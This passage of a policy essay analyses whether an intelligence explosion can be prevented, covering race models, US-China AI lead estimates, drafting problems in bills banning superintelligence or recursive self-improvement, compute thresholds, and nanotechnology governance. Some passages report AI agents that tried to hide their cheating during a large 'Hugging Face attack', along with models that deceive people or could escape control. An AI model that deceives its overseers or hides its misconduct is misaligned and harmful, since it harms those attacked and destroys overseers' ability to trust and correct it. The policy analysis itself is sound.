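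The right-hand column of the table shows the same thing. The risk of catastrophe lowers both results by 10, so it cancels out, and would still cancel if *L* were a thousand. Joining the race would stop being the better choice only if it raised the risk from 20% to 36% or more. In the left-hand column the catastrophe doesn't cancel, because a state that halts when its rival has halted avoids it. The gloomy result therefore applies when a rival is already racing, as the United States and China both are now. It gives neither of them a reason to break a halt that the other is keeping.

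States will also disagree about *p*. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, racing against a rival that has halted is worth 7 and halting is worth 4. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes the halt stable. Inspectors who report that the other side has stopped can help when both states put the risk at 20%, but a state that puts it at 5% learns from the same report that it can win by cheating. A 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks argues more generally that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

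Published estimates fall on both sides of 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the majority put it lower. These estimates concern advanced AI in general, and a race might be riskier. Still, a treaty's stability depends on its least worried member, and a government that shared Yann LeCun's low estimate of the danger would see little reason to comply.

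### How a race raises the risk

In the payoff example *p* is a fixed number, but competition can change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

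Consider a team that knows nothing about anyone's ability, including its own. If it cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But the team already wins one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A large *μ* means that ability matters much more than cutting corners, which makes everyone more careful.

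With *μ* = 2 and the highest enmity, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous in most situations. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters greatly. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. Reducing enmity between teams always helps. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

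Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. AI developers in 2026 can see one another's test scores within days of a release, so they are closer to the dangerous end of the table than to the safe end.

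This complicates a treaty, because states also need information to trust one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder agreement. Inspectors might solve this by confirming that a project has stopped without revealing how far it had got.

No team in the model can choose to halt, so the model can't show whether a ban would hold. It also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. The 0% comes from that assumption, and nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence completely safe. The model is more useful as an argument for partial measures. Merging projects, or keeping new ones out, should make a race less dangerous even if nobody can end it. An article from UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, proposes using public policy to make the race harder to enter, so that fewer groups feel pressure to neglect safety.

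### Why AI differs from the bomb

Several authors called for regulation to slow the field and allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. Supporters of the singularity hypothesis replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addresses this argument and sets out considerations that distinguish AI from nuclear weapons.

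Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared AI with nuclear weapons and found that some differences make cheating more attractive and others make it less so. The gain from winning could be much larger with AI. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and countries that lagged could still catch up. If an intelligence explosion made research fast enough, a lag of a few months could leave a rival many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. In the payoff example, this raises *B*, which makes cheating more attractive.

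A nuclear weapon mostly threatens people once somebody uses it, but developing AI could itself cause a catastrophe that would kill even the winner's population. This raises both *p* and *L* and makes a halt more attractive. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bomb, did consider whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because building it might kill everyone.

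Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons but would find it harder to coordinate. Inspectors would have to watch researchers and computers instead of rare materials, and a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore any later punishment. They also expected the powers most optimistic or cavalier about the risk to be more likely to take the lead. They thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks, but that an agreement to develop AI more carefully and share the benefits might be highly beneficial. Such an agreement would raise *R*.

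### What a halt by one country would buy

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop work toward superintelligence. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they expect the next contender to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

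They also describe AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. A government can solve this problem among its own companies by passing a law that applies to all of them, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

The six-month figure has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, reports that the gap is still six or seven months. It suggests adding about two months because American companies tend to keep their best models in-house longer before releasing them.

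The gap between American and Chinese AI may be narrowing. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence of scores on the LiveBench test. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, whereas the gap had been 15% earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware cites another set of tests, on which the best Chinese model scored 47 in November and the best American one 65. Neither difference shows directly how many months China is behind. Harder tasks may also reveal a gap that doesn't appear on a test where both countries do well, so the LiveBench result is weak evidence that China has nearly caught up.

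MIRI's six-month figure is the time China would need to reach the present American level, not the delay in reaching superintelligence. That delay depends on how far superintelligence is beyond the present level, which nobody knows, and on how fast Chinese companies would advance with no American company ahead of them.

Chinese companies would probably advance more slowly if the leading American companies stopped, because they learn a lot from them. They use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also buy specialised training data cheaply months after American companies paid full price, and copy techniques that others have already tested. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put the American companies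 about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap.

If the United States stopped today, Chinese companies could still learn from its existing models and might draw level in roughly the time MIRI gives. After that they would have no leader to copy and far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the main Chinese developers, put together. A halt in one country would therefore do more than move the work elsewhere, contrary to what the gel picture implies. It would still not prevent a singularity, since China could build up its own chip industry and keep going.

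A slowdown is easier for one country to sustain than a halt. A ChinaTalk article predicts that if the United States limited computing power, or the use of AI to automate AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Delaying the release of finished models for longer might leave the gap about the same, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, but it wouldn't slow research inside the American companies.

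American politicians and companies mostly want to protect their country's lead in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei kept that condition when he later called for a slowdown. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that lead.

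On this view, a lead gives a country time to work on safety, but somebody has to decide when the lead is large enough to use that way. Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. Some would increase it by speeding up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement, the process that a halt would be meant to stop.

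## What a law would have to forbid

Even if the United States and China trusted each other, they would have to agree on exactly what to give up, which is the third premise of the argument for prevention. A law could draw the line by form (machines that look or act human), capability (superintelligence), activity (AI improving AI) or input (training compute). Wherever the line is drawn, someone has to be able to tell when a developer is about to cross it, because prosecuting the developer after an intelligence explosion would be too late.

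### Machines that look or act human

A ban on human-like robots would do almost nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion. It would be easy to write and fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a machine has two arms and two legs.

A human-like body is neither necessary nor sufficient for Good's feedback loop, so banning humanoid robots would not prevent it. The ban would still allow a language model in a data centre to propose changes to training methods, write the code and run the experiments, and each success can make its successor better at the same work. Meanwhile, the ban would stop a car factory from using a humanoid robot to pack parts in boxes, even though ten thousand copies of that robot would not make the next one any cleverer.

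Robots could matter later if a shortage of chips or electricity slowed the loop, because they could build chip factories and power stations. But robotic arms bolted to the floor could do much of that work, so even then a law should not single out humanoid robots.

An older essay in The Regulatory Review describes a similar mismatch in the law. Many rules cover biological experiments that might accidentally create a "smart" laboratory animal, for instance by putting human neurons into a primate embryo. The essay found no rules for engineering that could lead to a singularity, though it described a machine with general intelligence as far more likely than such an animal. It attributed the danger to a machine's ability to write software that no person could write.

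Current rules on human-like machines have purposes other than preventing a singularity. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and step in if someone seemed dependent or suicidal. The measures would cover a companion chatbot of modest ability but not a research model that talks to nobody. China's policy on humanoid robots is meant to increase production. In 2023 the industry ministry called for mass production by 2025, and it later set up a committee to write technical standards. The European Union has no special law on humanoids. Its AI Act requires developers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and its machinery rules treat a humanoid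 much like any other machine that might injure someone.

Treaty talks on autonomous weapons concern machines that select and attack targets without a human decision. By September 2026, states had discussed these weapons in Geneva for over a decade without starting to negotiate a treaty. That month, at a forum in New York, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding agreement to begin at a review conference in November. Six governments sponsored the forum, along with the UN human rights office, the Red Cross, Aguirre's Future of Life Institute and others. A treaty on autonomous weapons could ban a crude drone that attacks anything warm, but it would not cover a highly capable research model that controls no weapon.

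### Systems more capable than people

Most campaigners want to ban superintelligence itself. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes the October 2025 statement, which calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until its two conditions are met. The demand does not define superintelligence, but a short preamble describes it as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That description is clear enough for a petition, but a court would also need to know which tasks count, who measures performance on them, and whether a system that fails at a few is exempt.

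American legislators have tried to be more exact. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models already match people at many tasks, so a court could have read this as a ban on products already on sale. The version in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* raises the threshold to exceeding human performance across "most domains", which probably exempts today's models, depending on how one counts domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

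A definition based on "most domains" has a serious gap, because an intelligence explosion requires superhuman ability in only one domain. An AI system that was far better than people at AI research but mediocre at everything else would be legal under the main definition, and it could design an illegal successor.

The sponsors try to close this gap by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. But existing models can deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in the Hugging Face attack. Read literally, the precursor clause would ban the kind of product that the new definition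 seems designed to allow.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state rather than by comparison with people. The definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or "render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes almost identical wording from the bill as Sobel introduced it. Because the definition depends on a system's capabilities rather than its owner's intentions, it includes obedient systems. It may also include systems well short of superintelligence, such as a hacking agent that the police could not stop.

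Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so developers find out by testing a model they have already trained. According to the Regulatory Review essay, people will keep arguing about whether a machine has reached general intelligence even after it has. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and report on whether they were approaching superintelligence. It would prohibit releasing an untested model, but a model can do AI research inside a company without being released.

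A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would intervene even later. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that a judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The bill might stop a disaster, but a company could comply with it and still build superintelligence.

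ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills" meant to give earlier warning: cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. If one of these skills approached a dangerous level, a minister could order the developer to stop, even if it had broken no rule. This is probably the best available answer to the problem of timing, but it makes the draft much broader than its title suggests. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into networks would be committing an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Good intentions would be no defence, even if the company wanted to help the networks' owners find weak points. High-risk technology includes weapons, vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm, and the law would bind the government too. These provisions are hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that the bill leaves AI for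 defence, science and industry alone.

### AI that improves AI

A ban on recursive self-improvement would address the feedback loop that Good described, but AI companies and politicians define the term differently. Anthropic reserves it for full autonomy, so a ban using its definition would outlaw something that no company is known to have done. In a policy document quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI sees early signs of it in present systems, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". By that wording, an engineer who uses an AI coding assistant to build a model is taking part in recursive self-improvement, so a ban would outlaw the way leading companies work in 2026.

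The narrow version has a lot of support, which is easier to give because nobody would have to stop anything yet. Casar says the American bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as happening without human input. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) says OpenAI opposes the fully autonomous kind until it can be done safely. Amodei has called it dangerous and ill-advised for any company.

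A ban on work "without human input" is also easy to get around, because a company can add a little human input. ControlAI's drafters addressed this problem in their definition of the precursor skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but their definition of automated AI research has no such clause. It covers an AI system that shapes the aims or methods of the research when a person has not specified or approved them before each material stage. An employee who approved forty machine-written research plans in one morning might therefore keep the company within the law. A judge could decide that such approval doesn't count, but the definition doesn't require that.

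Amodei has proposed a waiting period instead, which avoids having to decide how much human involvement is enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier away from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If every round of improvement needed a new model, a wait that long would allow at most four to six rounds a year, even if training took no time. It would not limit how much each round achieved, and companies could keep improving the tools around an existing model. They could also describe general research as safety work, since research that makes a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful too.

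A company is best placed to know that it is about to cross an activity line, because it has the records of what its models are doing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside companies. OpenAI proposes common measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, with independent assessments to keep policymakers informed. A government could use such measures as a warning, but it would still have to draw the line somewhere on a gradual scale. AI's share of the research at Anthropic, for example, rose steeply in 2026, but no single day marked the start of the loop.

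### The computing that goes in

Training compute is much easier to foresee. A developer planning a large training run has to reserve the chips and the time, so the developer, or an inspector with the same information, can estimate the number of operations before the run starts. For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute as the trigger for a pause. Tests of dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that testers think to look for, whereas a compute threshold applies before anyone knows what the model can do.

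Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Unless the law makes an exemption, a compute threshold covers a large weather-forecasting model as well as a large general one. It misses a small model trained with a very good method and every model already trained.

The threshold also has to change as methods improve. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The European Commission can update the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour this kind of quick revision and suggest that an expert panel use broad capability tests to decide when to lower the threshold. The panel would face some of the measurement problems that the threshold was meant to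 avoid, but a mistake would matter less if the panel had left a wide safety margin.

Drafters who start with a compute limit usually add a separate ban based on another criterion. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed thresholds that states would review every year, and called them "imperfect proxies". The treaty would separately ban human-level AI and superintelligence. It also shows that likeness to humans adds little to a definition of AI. A system can meet the treaty's description of AI in any of six ways. One is being "designed to think or act like a human", but another is being able to learn from experience, which already includes spam filters.

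The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), an American proposal, would impose a different kind of input limit by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centres. Building sites are hard to hide, but the ban would not prevent an intelligence explosion in existing data centres if they had enough chips.

### Three hard cases

The table applies the main proposals to three borderline cases. "US bill" means the one from Sanders and Casar, and "UK draft" means ControlAI's text.

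| | October 2025 statement | US bill | UK draft | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman at mathematics only** | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the threat to security | Depends on the training run |
| **Many ordinary agents working together** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed if each model is below the limit |
| **Routine improvement in training software** | Allowed | Allowed, except perhaps during the pause | Possibly an offence | Allowed |

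The mathematical system might meet the British definition, even though it looks harmless and ControlAI welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine in its campaign statement, quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. The definition does not require broad ability, so finding a quick way to break the encryption that armies and intelligence services use might be enough. Skill at mathematics may also carry over to programming and AI research. The British draft requires developers to manage abilities that are likely to improve a precursor skill indirectly, and mathematics could easily be one of them.

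The agents are harder to classify, because the definitions refer to "an AI" or "an AI system" without specifying whether a group counts as one. According to Axios, more than a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. A company could argue that each agent was ordinary, while a prosecutor could argue that the whole group was the system. ControlAI was aware of the issue, since its draft would have the government report to Parliament every year on the "aggregation or coalescence" of capabilities, but it left this out of the definition of superintelligence. A further clause could fix that, but it would have to specify where a group ends, which is difficult when agents from several companies work together over the internet.

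In the third case, an engineer finds a way to train any model with 5% less computing. The work is routine, and the engineer has no interest in superintelligence. Twenty such savings in succession would cut the computing needed to 36% of the original, so the same chips could do almost three times as much useful training. No single saving seems worth prosecuting, but together they have the same effect as buying a very large number of chips. A compute threshold would allow every one of these savings, and each would make the threshold less effective.

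ControlAI's draft might apply to the engineer through its recklessness rule. If someone's work is "materially connected" with a meaningful improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. It must then decide whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. Neither the engineer nor the employer could be confident of the answer for a saving that makes every model slightly better at everything.

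### Why research is harder to forbid than a product

A law against research is harder to write than a law against a product, which an inspector can find, test and seize. It has to describe work whose results nobody knows yet, and the same experiment may lead to both a better medical model and a better AI researcher. Drafters could instead define the banned research by its purpose, which people can disguise, or by its likely effect, which experts will disagree about.

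The wording of ControlAI's draft shows the difficulty. It defines automated AI research as an "objective" and then makes it a crime to engage in "activities falling within the description" of that objective. A lawyer could fix this wording, but two engineers could still write the same code, one to improve a spam filter and the other to build an automated researcher. The first engineer's purpose would be little excuse under the draft, because the main offence allows no defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

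Critics go further and call such a law impossible. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises an argument that superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge rather than a single product, so the United States cannot outlaw it any more than it can outlaw mathematics. This is a good objection to a ban on thinking about AI, but a weaker one to a ban on particular experiments. The United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research without outlawing physics.

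Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because a limit on computing alone would leave developers free to advance through better methods. Their example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. An advance like that can arrive with little warning, and a compute threshold that had seemed safe might no longer be safe.

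They also think the restriction could be narrow, exempting AI made for a particular application, such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so the restriction would not apply to most programmers. This addresses the worry about outlawing mathematics better than the problem of drafting the law, because the people with those skills would still need to know which of their ideas are illegal.

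Scher and colleagues would let developers use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist, in training runs large enough to need approval. An inspector would not have to judge whether a new method led toward superintelligence, because any method missing from the list would be forbidden until someone approved it. This rule is much easier to write than a ban on dangerous research. But it would also stop a lot of harmless work, and whoever kept the list would still have to judge which methods led toward superintelligence.

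## Restricting nanotechnology

The scope of a law against nanotechnology is also hard to define, because the word covers both the nanomaterials that companies already sell and molecular nanotechnology, which is very different. Molecular nanotechnology refers to hypothetical machines that would build products atom by atom and might copy themselves. Nearly all existing law concerns the materials rather than the machines that figure in arguments about a singularity.

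### What Drexler proposed

Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out some of the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and collide until some of them react. Drexler proposed using a tiny mechanical arm to hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. Billions of such steps would build an object with each atom in its planned place.

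The nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) reports in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that one arm in these designs has about four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls, and makes about a million placements a second. Drexler calculated that a factory of such devices, working in stages, could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds.

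Nanomaterials are much simpler. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) mentions tubes and hollow balls of carbon, which may harm someone who inhales them but can't build anything. The usual definition covers anything smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Jacobstein notes that most of chemistry would qualify by size alone.

Experiments have confirmed only small parts of Drexler's proposal. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and others have since made and broken single chemical bonds in a similar way. Chemists have also built molecules that work as motors. But nobody has demonstrated a machine that builds a complex solid product by placing molecules, let alone one that builds a copy of itself. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering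 hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in 2001 that nobody ever would, because the machine's arms would be too thick to work in such a small space and the atoms would stick to them.

Drexler replied that every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to instructions. Ribosomes prove that programmed molecular construction is possible, but they work in water and make proteins, whereas Drexler wanted machines made of something like diamond. The nearest thing to an artificial replicator in 2026 also comes from biology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a synthetic cell that researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living components. The cell copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations, but it provides little evidence about whether Drexler's machines would work.

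### Two links to a singularity

People connect molecular nanotechnology with a singularity in two ways. First, atomically precise factories might make processors far smaller and more efficient than today's, and Kurzweil expected molecular computing to replace conventional chips when they stopped improving. Second, a superintelligence might build molecular nanotechnology by solving design problems that people have been unable to solve.

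The second link dates back to Drexler's first book, in which he predicted that automated design systems would produce nanosystems too complex for human designers. *Nanotech and AI*, a Foresight Institute post from around 2009, forecast "real AI" in about a decade and real nanotechnology a decade after that. The forecast was a guess, but so far AI appears to be coming first, as it predicted.

Restricting molecular nanotechnology alone could prevent a singularity only if AI progress came to depend on it. The AI that did a growing share of Anthropic's research in 2026 ran on chips from ordinary factories, so even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban since 1986 would not have stopped it. If the feedback loop later slowed for lack of computing power and only molecular manufacturing could supply more, a ban might delay a singularity, or prevent one if nothing else could remove the bottleneck.

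The second link, in which a superintelligence designs nanofactories, gives even less reason to think a ban would prevent a singularity, because the singularity would already have happened. A ban might still limit what the superintelligence could do in the physical world, if it or its owners obeyed. Restricting AI would hold back nanotechnology more than restricting nanotechnology would hold back AI, at least if Drexler was right that the designs need automated designers.

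A much broader ban, covering all manufacturing below 100 nanometres, would affect AI immediately. Advanced chips have parts well under that size, so the law would in effect ban their production. Existing chips would still run, however, and the ban would also stop work on many medicines, batteries and water filters.

### Grey goo and Freitas's limits

The best-known argument for restricting nanotechnology concerns the destruction of the biosphere, not intelligence. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo. According to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, this scenario caused much of the public's unease about the field, though many scientists dismissed it.

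Freitas calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. He estimated that the smallest machine able to feed on living things and copy itself would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds per copy. At that rate, one machine and its copies could in theory take up all the carbon in the biosphere after about 109 doublings, which would take about three hours.

In practice, heat would greatly slow the process. Building a kilogram of machines by foreseeable methods would release about 100 million joules, and Freitas calculated that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Over 20 months, that would average about 10^16 watts, or roughly a twentieth of the sunlight that warms the Earth's surface. It would raise the average temperature by about 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold at which climate monitoring would detect it immediately. Faster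 replicators would release heat more quickly and be easier to notice. Slower ones might escape heat sensors, but they would need many years, and people could look for them by sampling soil, water and air.

The 20-month estimate assumes that the machines waste a lot of energy as heat. Drexler thought that some methods might in theory release only a thousandth as much. The last doubling could then take about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming, although Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient. Freitas also considered replicators that live in the air on sunlight and carbon dioxide. These would take only about three and a half hours to go from dimming the sun by a measurable 1% to blocking it out, though better dust monitors could detect them earlier. His conclusion that every scenario allows early detection therefore depends on having a good deal of detection equipment in place beforehand.

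Freitas made three recommendations:

- An immediate international moratorium on building machines that copy themselves and forage for their own materials. It would exempt biological work, which already had rules, and software simulations.
- Constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellites, as an extension of the programmes with which governments already observe the climate.
- A long-term research programme on defences.

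The satellites would detect replicators that had already escaped, but not a laboratory that was designing them. They would therefore help enforce the moratorium only after someone had broken it with disastrous results.

Defences against dangerous nanorobots would themselves be nanorobots, built and stockpiled in advance, so a complete ban on nanotechnology would rule them out. Freitas and Merkle (2004) conclude in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous. They think the attempt would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. Slowing those groups would matter only if the ban failed, since a ban that stopped everyone would leave nothing to defend against.

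### Safer designs and locked factories

Drexler, Merkle and others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to write rules for nanotechnology developers. The main rule in the version the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. A designer could make a replicator depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that it would stop copying itself if it escaped. Alternatively, the operator could transmit the building instructions from outside and stop the copying by switching off the transmitter.

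Another rule, meant to discourage evolution, is that a machine carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole text. Natural selection works on small errors that leave an organism alive and occasionally improve it, but with this encryption every error would be fatal. The guidelines also recommend built-in expiry dates, and audit trails that record what a replicating system has made.

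Developers would mostly monitor themselves. The 2006 version lets them score their own compliance from 0 to 5. The earlier version suggests that insurers could offer discounts to companies that certify their compliance, and Joy, who took part in a discussion of the draft, proposed making insurance compulsory. Both versions mention laboratory certificates and random inspections as possible later steps, but neither sets up a body to carry them out.

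These rules are a good way to prevent accidents. A careful company would lose little by following them, because molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Jacobstein, drawing partly on later work by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, describes factories made of specialised machines, each of which would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb if removed. But someone who wanted a weapon could leave out the safeguards, and Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined opponent can get around most such guidelines.

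Neither version of the guidelines endorses a treaty, and both warn that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein adds that governments can control nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, but mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is available everywhere.

The argument about the 0.01% assumes that such a small group could succeed. Nobody has yet built a molecular factory, even though everyone is free to try and to publish the results. One ten-thousandth of that effort, carried out in secret, would probably make little progress for a long time. The argument becomes much stronger once someone has shown how to build one, or if the evaders have an AI system that can do most of the research. A ban would therefore work best before the first success, but it is also hardest to justify then because the technology's effects are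 still difficult to predict, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed in 2003 to build controls into nanofactories. According to Hughes's summary, encrypted software would prevent a nanofactory from making dangerous substances or devices and would resist tampering and copying. Only vetted and supervised engineers could see the source code. Whoever controlled the software would therefore decide what the factory could make.

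Hughes mentions a similar idea for biology. The geneticist George Church proposed that machines for making DNA should carry electronic locators and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would register the machines with an international authority and sell them only to approved laboratories.

A locked nanofactory would remove the need for inspectors in every workshop, but the lock would protect people only as long as nobody built a factory without one. The locked model would therefore have to come first, be good enough to discourage competitors, and block the production of parts for an unlocked factory. To help prevent a singularity, it would also have to restrict powerful computers, which are among the products customers would want most. A controller who approved ordinary processors would be deciding how much computing power the world could have.

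### Moratoriums, arms control and small laboratories

The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Hughes says it would have covered all nanotechnological research until people had investigated every safety issue and dealt with the social effects. The group's immediate concern was pollution from nanomaterials, so regulators would have had to monitor the laboratories and factories that handled them. The group also proposed a United Nations convention under which governments would assess new technologies before using them.

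No government adopted the moratorium. The conditions for ending it were so broad that it might have become permanent, which made it hard to accept for countries that saw nanomaterials as a growing industry. It was also badly suited to preventing a singularity, because a company could have met the safety condition by proving its sunscreen particles harmless, which has no bearing on self-copying machines or superintelligence.

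In 2002 the disarmament writer Sean Howard called for an "Inner Space Treaty" to stop states from using control over atoms and molecules to make new weapons of mass destruction. He drew an analogy with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans such weapons in orbit. States would have had to monitor one another's research, because inspectors would find it hard to detect such small weapons once they were finished.

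In a 2006 book on military nanotechnology, the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed narrower limits, including bans on most very small robots and missiles and on firearms and ammunition that contain no detectable metal. Inspectors visiting military sites could measure a robot or test a gun for metal without understanding how it was made. This makes compliance with his limits much easier to check than compliance with Howard's treaty, but his limits would allow the research and the factories. An army could comply with all of them and still use molecular manufacturing to build better computers.

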